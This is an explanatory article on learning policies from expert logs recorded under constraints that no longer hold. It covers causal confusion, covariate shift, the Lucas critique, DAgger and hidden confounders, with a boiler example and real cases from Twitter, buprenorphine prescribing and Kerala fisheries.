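# Learning from expert logs recorded under constraints that no longer hold

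## What an expert log records and what it leaves out

An expert log is a stored record of situations and the actions an expert took in them. Hospitals keep such records of treatments, factories of production schedules, and power plants of control settings. People usually set up these records for billing, auditing or handing over a shift, not for training AI. Engineers now train AI systems on them, by having a system copy the expert or work out which recorded actions led to good results. Researchers also use them to infer what people value. Each decision in a log depended on the equipment that worked, the rules in force and the facts the expert knew at the time. Some of the limits these imposed have since disappeared, and the log seldom records the change. A lapsed constraint is a limit that bound the expert at the time but does not hold where the learned system will act.

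Suppose a boiler has a cracked valve that makes any load above 60 units dangerous. The operator runs the boiler at 60, opens a bypass line by hand to carry steam past the valve, listens for a vibration that no sensor records, and lowers the load when it starts. Later the plant fits a new valve that is safe up to 120 units. The log contains years of readings of steam demand, pressure, load setting and bypass position from when the old valve was in place, but no record of the crack, the vibration or the replacement. A system that faithfully imitates the logged actions will run the repaired boiler at half its safe load with the bypass open.

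### Ways of learning from recorded decisions

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating proficient agents, collectively called the expert. It uses "demonstrations" to mean data that show both the situation and the action the expert took in it. An expert log is a set of demonstrations that were not staged for a learner. Someone who demonstrates a task for a robot can allow for the conditions the robot will face, but the boiler operator was not teaching anyone.

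Behavioural cloning, the most direct method, treats the recorded action as the right one for each recorded situation and fits a rule to predict it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University whose small neural network learned in the late 1980s to turn input images into driving actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the system trained in this way, the imitator, receives only the action the expert selected, with no indication of how close the alternatives came. Imitation in general also does not aim to outdo the expert, so the performance of an operator working under a 60-unit limit becomes the upper limit for the imitator.

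Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, normally by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log without running new trials. That log has to include rewards, which Osa and colleagues treat as optional in a set of demonstrations. Even with rewards, the log shows only the results of actions somebody took, so it has no data on running the old boiler at 90, which nobody did.

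Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behaviour as given and infers the reward function that would explain it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis recommend it for cases where copying may fail because the environment or the task has changed, and a new valve is such a change. But the inference depends on what the analyst believes the expert could have done. An analyst who assumes that the operator was free to choose 120 will conclude from a steady 60 that the operator preferred low loads, and will apply that preference to the new equipment.

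Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training log and those met in use. Osa and colleagues attribute it in imitation learning to the cost of collecting demonstrations for every situation, which leaves the learner to meet states the expert never visited. A lapsed constraint can make the expert's logged responses wrong even without covariate shift. Suppose a steam demand of 100 came up every day under the old valve and still does. The readings are familiar but the correct response to them has changed, so a check that compares new inputs with old ones would not detect the problem.

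### A model of a logged decision

Write $s$ for the situation as the log describes it and $a$ for an action. The constraints of the time, $c$, leave the expert a feasible set of actions, $F_c(s)$. The hidden context, $z$, covers facts that influenced the action or its result and are missing from the log. The reward $r(s,a,z)$ measures how good the result is. The expert then picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in F_c(s)} \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,a,z)\,]$$

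where the expectation averages over whatever the expert cannot foresee. The log keeps $s$ and $a$. It drops $c$, $z$ and, usually, $r$. For the boiler, $s$ is demand and pressure, $c$ is the crack that caps the load at 60, $z$ includes the vibration, and $r$ might be the value of the steam less the expected cost of an accident. Real experts also slip and follow habit. The model leaves that out because the errors at issue arise even when the expert is flawless.

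What behavioural cloning recovers from such a log follows directly. Suppose the expert knows $z$. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible imitator converges on the frequency with which the expert took each action in situation $s$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{c,z} p_{\text{log}}(c,z \mid s)\; \mathbf{1}[\,a = a^*(s,c,z)\,]$$

Here $p_{\text{log}}$ is how often each combination of constraint and hidden context accompanied $s$ during the recording, and the bracketed term is 1 when the expert would choose $a$ under that combination and 0 otherwise. Every entry in the boiler log was recorded with the cracked valve, so $c$ has a single value. More years of the same log would make the estimate more precise, but $c$ would still have only that value. The imitator would score very well on entries held back from training, because those were recorded with the cracked valve too.

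Four things can change after the recording stops.

- The feasible set: the new valve raises the highest safe load from 60 to 120.
- The frequency of hidden contexts: if the crack caused most of the vibration, a condition that came up weekly may now come up once a year, and the operator's average caution no longer fits.
- The consequences of actions: opening the bypass used to spare a weak valve, and with a sound one it may only waste steam.
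- The goal: an owner who wanted output may now want low fuel use, in which case even a perfectly recovered old reward misleads.

Replacing one part can cause everything on that list except the last item. The distinctions still matter because the missing knowledge comes from different sources. The valve's data sheet gives the new load limit, but finding out what the bypass now does takes engineering knowledge or a trial, and only the owner can decide the goal.

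An imitator that copied the bypass would learn a workaround as its policy. It could also learn the wrong reason for the load setting. An open bypass line and a load of 60 always occur together in this log, so an imitator that receives the bypass position as an input may learn to predict the load from it. This is causal confusion, which means relying on something that accompanied the decision but did not cause it.

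### Where constraints come from

Experts can be constrained by physical limits or an interface, by law, by their resources, or by the information they have. The real cases below differ a good deal in how visible the constraint was and in what happened once it no longer applied.

Twitter's length limit was an unusually visible interface constraint. The platform accepted no message longer than 140 characters until 7 November 2017, when it doubled the limit to 280 for most languages. It chose the new limit using logs written under the old one. Its engineers fitted a log-normal curve to the lengths of tweets, leaving out the cluster near the limit. The number of tweets just below 140 characters in excess of the curve measured how many people were shortening their text to fit. The part of the curve beyond any given length estimated how many tweets would exceed a limit set there. By this estimate,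 9% of English tweets did not fit into 140 characters, and a limit of 274 would have accommodated 99% without shortening.

Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, applied the same method to a 1% sample of tweets from January 2017 to October 2019 and compared the estimates with what people later wrote. On the web interface, the estimate before the switch was that the limit affected 18.35% of tweets, and afterwards 24.81% exceeded 140 characters. On mobile devices the two figures were much closer, at 9.06% and 10.88%. The forecast was fairly accurate for the first weeks, but behaviour then drifted for about six months and a new cluster formed at 280 characters, making up 6.88% of web tweets. The old log was therefore enough to detect the constraint and estimate its immediate effect, but it was a poorer guide to how people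 would write once they were used to the longer limit. The old limit had also affected wording. Tweets written under it had fewer fillers, adverbs and conjunctions than later tweets of the same length, while the use of verbs and negations held steady. An imitator trained on the older tweets would presumably reproduce the clipped style as if it were the writers' own.

Legal constraints can be harder to find in the data, and removing them can matter less than expected. American clinicians who wanted to prescribe buprenorphine, a drug for opioid use disorder, long needed a permission called the X-waiver, which limited how many patients each could treat. *At a Crossroads* reports that the cap was 30 patients in the first year and, under a 2006 amendment, 100 thereafter, with a maximum of 275 from 2016. A clinician who turned away a 101st patient in 2010 may have had no medical reason. The waiver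 ended in January 2023, and clinicians now need only an ordinary Drug Enforcement Administration licence, as *The potential impact of clinical decision support* explains. Yet *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in the state's monthly prescriptions, either in the month after the waiver ended or in the trend afterwards.

This fits the model, because enlarging the feasible set changes the choice only if the old limit was binding, meaning the expert would have chosen something else without it. Prescribing had been low even among clinicians who held the waiver, so other obstacles were evidently limiting it. A statewide total could still hide clinicians who had been stuck at their cap, and the repeal would matter for a log of their decisions.

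The sardine fishery of northern Kerala, in India, was constrained in both resources and information. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) draws on a weekly survey of 300 fishing units there from September 1996 to May 2001. Boats could normally visit only one market a day, because fuel was expensive and most beach markets closed at eight in the morning. Nobody at sea could find out the prices along the coast. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at two markets within fifteen kilometres were about to leave without any fish.

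Before mobile phones arrived, every fishing unit in the survey sold in its home zone. Coverage then reached three regions at different dates. In each region, 30 to 40% of fishermen began to sell elsewhere once they had phones, while all sales stayed local in regions still without coverage. This staggered timing is good evidence that information caused the change. The resource constraint remained, since a boat still made one trip to market, but its crew now knew which market to choose.

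A sales log from 1996 would have supported the rule "sell at home" without exception. Fishermen could still sail to the same harbours without knowing the prices there, but they could not base their choice on those prices. The boiler's hidden context is the reverse case, because the operator heard the vibration but the log omits it. Phones would not necessarily have changed the rule everywhere. Tenhunen's *Digital ethnography of mobiles* cites later fieldwork by Srinivasan and Burrel, who concluded that northern Kerala was a special case because its coastline and credit relationships let fishermen use their phones to sell to different markets.

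### Two early statements of the problem

Management researchers were fitting rules to expert logs in the early 1960s. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Bowman derived the coefficients of rules for scheduling production and employment from managers' own past decisions, instead of from a model of costs, as was usual. The theory was that managers decide well on average but erratically from one occasion to the next, so a rule that captures the average should beat the person. Bowman examined four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reports that the fitted rules would have improved on the actual decisions in three of them.

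Bowman's theory works only if the average past decision suits the present situation, and Kunreuther found a case where it did not. In *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969), a study of an electronics firm, a rule based on average behaviour did considerably better than the manager's initial production plans, which were based on limited information about future sales. Once the manager had reliable information about the sales of particular items, the manager's actual decisions were clearly better than the rule's.

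Armstrong points out that a regression will show no effect for a factor that never varied in the data, as the boiler's load limit never did. Armstrong suggests giving the expert made-up cases that vary whatever was constant in the past but might change in future. Here, that would mean asking the operator what load a sound valve should carry. Armstrong also discusses what the psychologist Paul Meehl called a "broken leg" cue, a decisive fact that the model's data didn't cover, such as a racehorse's broken leg. Fitted rules ought to fail on such cases, but Armstrong observed that no researcher had found the problem serious. This is weak reassurance, because in five of the eleven comparisons Armstrong tabulates, the researchers tested the rule on the same cases they had used to build it, so nothing could have changed in between.

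Economics has the sharper statement. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), considered the large forecasting models of the day, which had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

with $y$ the state of the economy, $x$ government policy and other outside forces, $\varepsilon$ random shocks, and $\theta$ a set of parameters estimated from past data. Economists used such models to compare policies by changing $x$ and holding $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the decision rules of households and firms, and that each of those rules was the best response to the situation its owner was in. A new policy changes the situation, so the best responses change, and $\theta$ changes with them. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

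The error can be large. Economists had estimated how a tax credit affects business investment by assuming that firms regarded any credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy sooner, while the credit lasts. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave, though he expected that treating delays more realistically would reduce the ratio somewhat.

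Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short periods, but denied that this was any evidence about a change of policy. Likewise, an imitator's success in predicting every entry in the boiler log is no evidence about how it would perform with a new valve. The imitator's position is worse, because it replaces the person who would have adapted to the change, whereas in Lucas's examples the firms still adapt and only the economist's forecast is wrong. Lucas proposed estimating how $\theta$ itself depends on the policy in force. For the boiler, that would take records from both valves, or enough engineering knowledge to work out what the operator would have done with the new one.

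## Causal confusion: copying what accompanies a decision instead of its reason

An imitator that predicts the boiler's load from the position of the bypass line makes a mistake that engineers of self-driving cars have often seen. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the standard account of this mistake, defines causal confusion as a cloned policy failing because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions.

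De Haan and colleagues describe two neural networks of the same design that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after somebody brakes, it does not brake for a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues regard a policy that gets worse with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

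### Seeing the light on and switching it on

The recorded situation at time $t$ is $X^t = (X^t_1, \dots, X^t_n)$, and the expert's action is $A^t$. In the causal graph, only the components of $X^t$ that cause the action have arrows to $A^t$. The rest are nuisance variables. The previous situation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, have arrows to every component of $X^t$, so a nuisance variable can correlate with the action even though the expert ignored it.

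A log provides estimates of $p(a \mid x)$, the probability of action $a$ among the moments when $x$ occurred. An imitator in control needs $p(a \mid do(x))$, the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if somebody set the situation to $x$ from outside. An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a driver brakes in 10% of video frames, and a driver who brakes in one frame is still braking in the next one 90% of the time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. Then

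$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.9, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.1$$

Switching the light on by hand changes nothing on the road, so the driver still brakes in 10% of frames. But a policy that brakes exactly when the light is on would match 98% of the recorded actions, missing only the frames in which the driver starts or stops braking. If this policy controlled a car that set off with the light off, it would never brake.

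De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner which gets $p(a \mid do(x))$ right everywhere must also have the right causal graph, but the log may not reveal that graph. They tested this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and added the car's previous action to the recorded situation as a nuisance variable. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654, so the strength of the association did not separate them. Standard causal-discovery methods check whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous moment, $Z^t$, is known. On that test all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, as if none of the variables were a cause. The test fails here because the car's present state follows exactly from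 the previous moment and so adds no information, which leaves intervention as the remaining option.

### More information, worse control

The main experiments in the same paper recreate the brake-light problem in MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One set of imitators received the normal input, and another also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies reached almost zero error on expert data held back from training. With more demonstrations, the normal imitators approached the expert's score. Those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the normal imitators did but played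 worse.

A planted input shows only that the failure can happen. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues used results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). That team trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each policy received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's past positions.

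| Overhead plan | Car's own history | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert. (The figure is really a cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action.) The distance is how far the car drove on average before the game had to take over, and the paper gives no unit for it. With history, the policies predicted the expert better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced only the first pair of rows, but the second pair shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data distribution, which is close to the same diagnosis because the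 held-out frames also come from that distribution. Their table does not show which inputs the policies relied on, so causal confusion remains a plausible inference here.

### Inertia and copycat policies

In both experiments, the suspect input contains information about the expert's recent past. Such cases are common enough to have names. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. That prediction is nearly always right in recorded traffic, since a stopped car is usually waiting for something. But a policy that has learned it may stop at a red light and never set off again.

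The copycat problem is an imitator's tendency to repeat the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover the last action from its inputs. To look for it on six simulated robots, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots, and on Hopper the prediction error was about eight times smaller. Some imitators trained to control HalfCheetah, a running robot, never moved from their starting position.

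Leaving out the history is a poor solution because it also removes information the imitator needs. Wen and colleagues had hidden the robots' velocities, which an imitator can estimate only by comparing successive observations. Adding the previous observation improved the score in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the score rose from −38 to 820, against 1,336 for the expert. But the previous observation also misled the imitator, so they trained a second network to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal features and the current action, and trained the imitator to make that prediction fail. This removes only the information about the previous action that the current action does not also contain. The score in Hopper rose from 293 to 1,086, against 1,780 for the expert, but in Humanoid it stayed at 671, against 4,963.

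An hourly plant log would almost automatically satisfy both conditions. If the operator changes the load twice a shift, "same as last hour" predicts nearly every entry well, but it is useless when the operator's judgement mattered.

### Choosing between causal graphs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose starts by training one network to act under every possible causal graph. A graph $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, where a one means that the corresponding input is a cause of the action. With three inputs, such as steam demand, pressure and bypass position, there are $2^3 = 8$ graphs. For each training example the method draws a graph at random, blanks out the inputs marked zero, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from what remains:

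$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi([\,x \odot G,\; G\,])$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The network also receives $G$ so it can distinguish a blanked input from a true zero. Each $G$ gives a policy that fits the same log using a different set of causes.

The next step needs evidence from outside the log, which can come from the expert or from trial runs. With an expert, the method runs a mixture of the policies and finds the situations where they disagree most. The expert says what to do in them, and the method then favours the graphs whose policies match the answers. With trial runs, the method picks a graph, runs that graph's policy for a whole episode, and records the total reward. In both modes, it fits a linear model with one weight per input to avoid scoring all $2^n$ graphs separately, then chooses the most probable graph.

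On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial episodes were enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Querying the expert also helped on these two tasks but not on the Atari games, where trial episodes still worked. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

The usual alternative is DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It trains a clone, runs it, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the clone reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This can correct the clone without identifying causes. If the clone stays stopped at a green light because it was stopped a moment ago, the expert's answer is "go", and enough such answers break the false association. However, DAgger can require many expert queries. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, it took hundreds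 on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach comparable scores.

The comparison came out differently when Wen and colleagues hid the velocities. The graph search could run on four of their six tasks, and it scored below plain cloning with history on all four. It needs inputs that each represent one thing, and Wen and colleagues think it failed to extract such inputs from their data. With 1,000 queries, DAgger scored 2,170 on the two-legged Walker2d, compared with 592 for plain cloning and 2,428 for the expert. When an expert is available to answer queries, DAgger has the better record on these harder tasks.

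### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that causality has little to do with these failures. They point out that the imitator in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues received everything the expert had acted on, which makes $p(a \mid x)$ and $p(a \mid do(x))$ equal. In the brake light example, the gap between 0.9 and 0.1 appears when $x$ contains only the light. If $x$ also describes the road, a driver who brakes only for the road will brake equally often whether the light came on by itself or was switched on by hand. The log therefore contains the right answer in the 2% of frames where the light and the driver's action disagree, and a sufficiently flexible clone would learn it from unlimited data covering every situation.

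On this account, the clone fails because of covariate shift driven by feedback. A clone with limited data or a limited model makes a few errors, mostly where the convenient input misleads. Each error then changes the clone's next input. If a car brakes wrongly, its next input shows that it has just been braking, so it brakes again.

How bad this gets depends on the regime. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy, $\epsilon$ the clone's error rate per step on the expert's data, $T$ the number of steps, and $J(\pi)$ the total cost of a policy $\pi$, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1.

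- In the easy regime, the clone's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data drives $\epsilon$ to zero, and cloning works.
- In the hard regime it cannot, and the clone may reach situations that the expert never visited. The guarantee for cloning is only $J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. DAgger improves it to $J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, where $u$ bounds the extra cost that one wrong action can cause.
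- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the model is again too limited, but the expert visited every situation at least occasionally. If the clone reaches no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert did, the guarantee for cloning is $J(\pi^*) + TCu\epsilon$, or the hard-regime bound if that is smaller.

For a run of 1,000 steps with one error per thousand and $u = 1$, the hard-regime bound allows 1,000 units of extra cost, the maximum possible. DAgger's bound allows one unit, and the Goldilocks bound allows ten when $C = 10$. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can replace the expert in the Goldilocks regime. The learner runs its policy in the simulator, estimates how much more often it reaches each situation than the expert did, and gives the situations it reaches more often greater weight in the log.

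Their experiments support their claim on the simple tasks. With a larger network and longer training, their clones scored −107.8 on MountainCar without the previous action and −105.4 with it, compared with the expert's −99.6. Scores on HalfCheetah also barely changed. With the previous action, the mean score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, but scores varied so widely that either drop is weak evidence of harm. Weak cloning is a concern in this literature. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) repeated the previous-action test with clones that had already failed without the extra input, scoring 127 on Hopper against the expert's 3,570. Their result is therefore little evidence of how the input affects a competent clone.

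The objection is weaker where the imitator cannot observe the whole situation. Spencer and colleagues ran no experiments of this kind themselves. They relied on those of Wen and colleagues, noting that a better network without the adversary often did about as well as DAgger. This holds for HalfCheetah (1,260, against 1,270 for DAgger with 1,000 queries) and roughly for Ant. But the better network scored only 962 on Walker2d, against 2,170 for DAgger, and 473 on Hopper, against 1,120, so it repairs only some of the damage. Spencer and colleagues also concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert acted on information the imitator never receives. Most expert logs omit information of that kind, so the concession applies to many of them. For logs from fully observed tasks, their advice to try careful cloning first looks right.

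### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Robot-control models are now far larger than in these experiments, but they still fail in this way. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table in fixed positions during training. The standard policy succeeded in 89% of trials with those cubes present and in 23% without them. A version that added the graph search of de Haan and colleagues, using trial runs, succeeded in 82% of trials without them.

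Feedback cannot be the main explanation here, because nothing the robot did made the cubes disappear. Cubes that never moved could not have correlated with the expert's actions either, so part of the problem may just be an unfamiliar image. The paper's comparisons support this. The same training with a randomly chosen graph already reached 48% success, so a good part of the gain came without finding any causes. Training on demonstrations with one to six distracting cubes in varying places, each number equally likely, did best, at 91%. The search over graphs also scales badly, because the camera image yields 153,600 features and the number of possible graphs is 2 to that power.

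The November 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues studies how to correct a robot model already in use. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small added module learns the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the base model's action $a_b$. The robot then executes $a_b + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the module's output. The module worked better without $a_b$ as an input, although including it is the obvious design. In a simulated task of placing a soft thermal pad, the base model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a module that did not receive $a_b$ raised the rate to 95.0%, while adding one that did lowered it to 40.0%.

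The module's training target is $a_h - a_b$, so a module that receives $a_b$ can copy it with the sign reversed. This cancels the base model's output, and the module must then learn all of $a_h$ from the images. Guo and colleagues prove that the best such module is equivalent to the best clone trained from scratch on the operator's takeovers, however much data there is.

The paper presents this as causal confusion that more data cannot cure, which seems a little too strong. With enough takeovers, a clone of the operator would perform well. The module fails because it is small and the takeovers are few, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues would say. The confused module also covered the target area better than the base model did (50.9% against 39.3%), although it succeeded less often. Whatever the failure is called, removing one input that looked helpful more than doubled the success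 rate.

### False causes and obsolete causes

All this work assumes that a learner should learn the expert's true reasons. That assumption may fail when a constraint has lapsed, because the expert may have rightly acted on a reason that no longer applies. Such an obsolete cause differs from a false cause, like the brake light, which the expert did not act on.

Leave out the vibration and suppose the boiler operator met the steam demand $d$ up to whatever load the valve could bear:

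$$a = \min(d,\, L), \qquad L = \begin{cases} 60 & \text{with the cracked valve} \\ 120 & \text{with a sound valve} \end{cases}$$

The operator opened the bypass because of the crack and kept the load down because of the crack, but did not use the bypass position to choose the load. An imitator that sets the load to 60 because the bypass is open has learned a false cause. Now take one that has avoided this error completely. It has the right causal graph, and it predicts correctly what the old operator would have done if somebody had closed the bypass by hand or changed the demand:

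$$p(a = 60 \mid do(d = 100),\, do(\text{bypass closed})) = 1$$

The plant then installs the new valve. Demand is 100, which the new valve can safely carry, but the imitator sets 60. Its model of the old operator is correct, but the setting is wrong because the equation describes a person working with a cracked valve. The crack was not an input and never varied in the log.

The graph search would not help, because each of its eight candidate policies learned from a log in which no load exceeded 60, even on days when demand was 100. Trial runs on the repaired boiler could rule out the bypass as a cause, but only in favor of another reason for staying at or below 60. Reweighting the log has the same limitation. Spencer and colleagues' guarantees all compare the imitator with $J(\pi^*)$, the cost of the expert's own policy, so an imitator with no error satisfies them even while it runs the new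 valve at half its capacity.

DAgger could help if the operator who answers its queries knows about the new valve. That operator will say 100, and a few hundred such answers, given under the present constraint, would retrain the imitator. An operator who looks at the recorded readings and pictures the old valve will say 60, so somebody has to make sure the expert knows what has changed.

A log can record the true cause of a decision even if that cause no longer applies. When a clinician turned away a 101st buprenorphine patient under the old legal cap, the number of current patients caused the refusal, and a clinic's records could easily include that number. Because the number varied, an imitator could learn its effect exactly and correctly predict what that clinician would have done with 99 patients or with 101. After the cap's repeal, the same imitator would keep refusing patients for a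 reason that was no longer valid.

An imitator that has learned a false cause tends to fail as soon as it takes control, even with the old valve still in place, so a supervised trial can expose it. One that has learned an obsolete cause would pass that trial, because it does what the operator did and gets the same results. After the repair, it produces less steam than the boiler could safely deliver, but people may not notice if they all expect to see 60.

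## What the expert knew and the log did not record

An imitator can identify every true cause among its inputs and still choose the wrong action, because the expert may also have acted on something missing from them. The boiler log omits the vibration that made the operator lower the load, so the same demand and pressure precede a load of 60 on some days and 40 on others. An imitator with unlimited data would choose between the two loads at random, in the right proportion but often on the wrong days. Hospital and audit records have the same gap, since doctors can see how ill a patient looks and auditors follow unwritten conventions.

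### Knowledge and noise

Experts do not know all of the hidden context either. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, therefore divides it in two. Write $u^o_t$ for what the expert observed at time $t$ and the log omits, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ for disturbances that the expert did not observe. The recorded action is then

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

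where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Shao calls $u^o$ privileged information and $u^\varepsilon$ confounding noise.

Shao's example is an airline whose staff set a profit margin on each ticket. The staff know about seasonal demand and coming events, which are privileged information because the dataset omits them. The final price also includes operating costs, which are noise because they fluctuate and the staff do not know them when they set the margin.

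For the boiler, the vibration is privileged information. Suppose the load regulator adds noise by drifting, so that the boiler runs a few units above or below the load the operator chose. The log records the actual load. The drift also changes the pressure, so load and pressure move together for a reason unrelated to the operator's judgement.

An imitator should try to recover the vibration, which helped the operator make good decisions, and ignore the drift, because copying it means copying an error. Including the last few hours of pressure readings may help the imitator recover the vibration, but it also exposes the imitator to the effects of the drift.

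### When cloning still works

Unrecorded knowledge is harmless if it affects the result only through the expert's action. Suppose the operator sometimes lowered the load because of a headache. A clone that lowers the load equally often, at random moments, gets the same results on average, because the headache doesn't affect the boiler. An unrecorded vibration does matter, because it means a high load is more dangerous than usual.

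Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact criterion for when cloning works. It uses the causal graph, which for the boiler is

$$\text{load} \leftarrow \text{vibration} \rightarrow \text{result} \qquad \text{load} \leftarrow \text{demand} \rightarrow \text{result} \qquad \text{load} \rightarrow \text{result}$$

We apply the criterion by deleting every arrow that leaves the action, here load → result, and looking for a set of recorded inputs $Z$ that makes the action and the result independent in the remaining graph once $Z$ is known. If such a set exists, cloning from exactly those inputs, $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$, reproduces the expert's distribution of results. If none exists, no policy can guarantee this for every system that fits the graph. The log does not have to contain rewards.

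In the boiler's graph, knowing the demand blocks the path through demand, but nothing in the log blocks the path through the vibration, so cloning has no guarantee. If the unrecorded factor were a headache instead of the vibration, it would affect the result only through the load, and knowing the demand would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues use drone footage of a motorway to illustrate how an open path can harm imitation. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front. Unlike the dashboard light in the example of causal confusion, this tail light influences the driver behind it. In their simplest version, the recorded reading and the tail light are each 0 or 1, and the right action depends on whether they are equal. The driver sees both and is always right. The light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the reading is, so the clone, like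 any other rule that uses only the reading, is right half the time.

Extra inputs can also do harm. In another version, the footage also shows a car in the left lane, whose braking responds to both the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the result, but the driver's speed does not depend on it. An imitator that uses the left car's braking as an input will therefore vary its speed with the weather. Zhang and colleagues trained one imitator with this input and one without it, then added up the absolute differences between each imitator's distribution of results and the expert's. The total was 0.2937 with the extra input and 0.0018 without it. Unlike the harm in the objection by Spencer and colleagues, this harm doesn't depend on the imitator's errors feeding back into its inputs.

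Some logs allow imitation even when the criterion fails. Suppose the action affects the result only through a quantity that the log records. If the learner can also determine from the log how a change of policy would change that quantity, it can look for a policy that gives the quantity the same distribution as it had under the expert. Zhang and colleagues call such a quantity a surrogate. In a test where the action affected the result through images of handwritten digits, this method's distribution of results differed from the expert's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for ordinary cloning.

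These guarantees depend on a correct graph and a world in which only the actor changes, so they no longer hold once the plant replaces the valve.

### Inferring the context from history

An imitator may be able to recognise a hidden context from its effects if the context lasts long enough. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the context stays the same for a whole episode and only the expert knows it.

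In their simplest task, one of several levers is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but it is sometimes wrong. Suppose there are five levers and the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The expert pulls the correct lever 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. A learner that doesn't know the correct lever can still find it by trying the levers and counting the signals for each.

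A clone can fail at this even though it receives the whole history of pulls and signals. Suppose its first pull is a random choice of lever 1, and the signal is negative. The probability that lever 1 is correct should now be

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.10$$

But the clone learned from a log in which somebody who knew the answer made every pull. In that log, a pull of lever 1 is strong evidence that lever 1 is correct. The expert would pull it with probability 0.8 if it were correct and 0.05 if another lever were, so the clone arrives at

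$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.05 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

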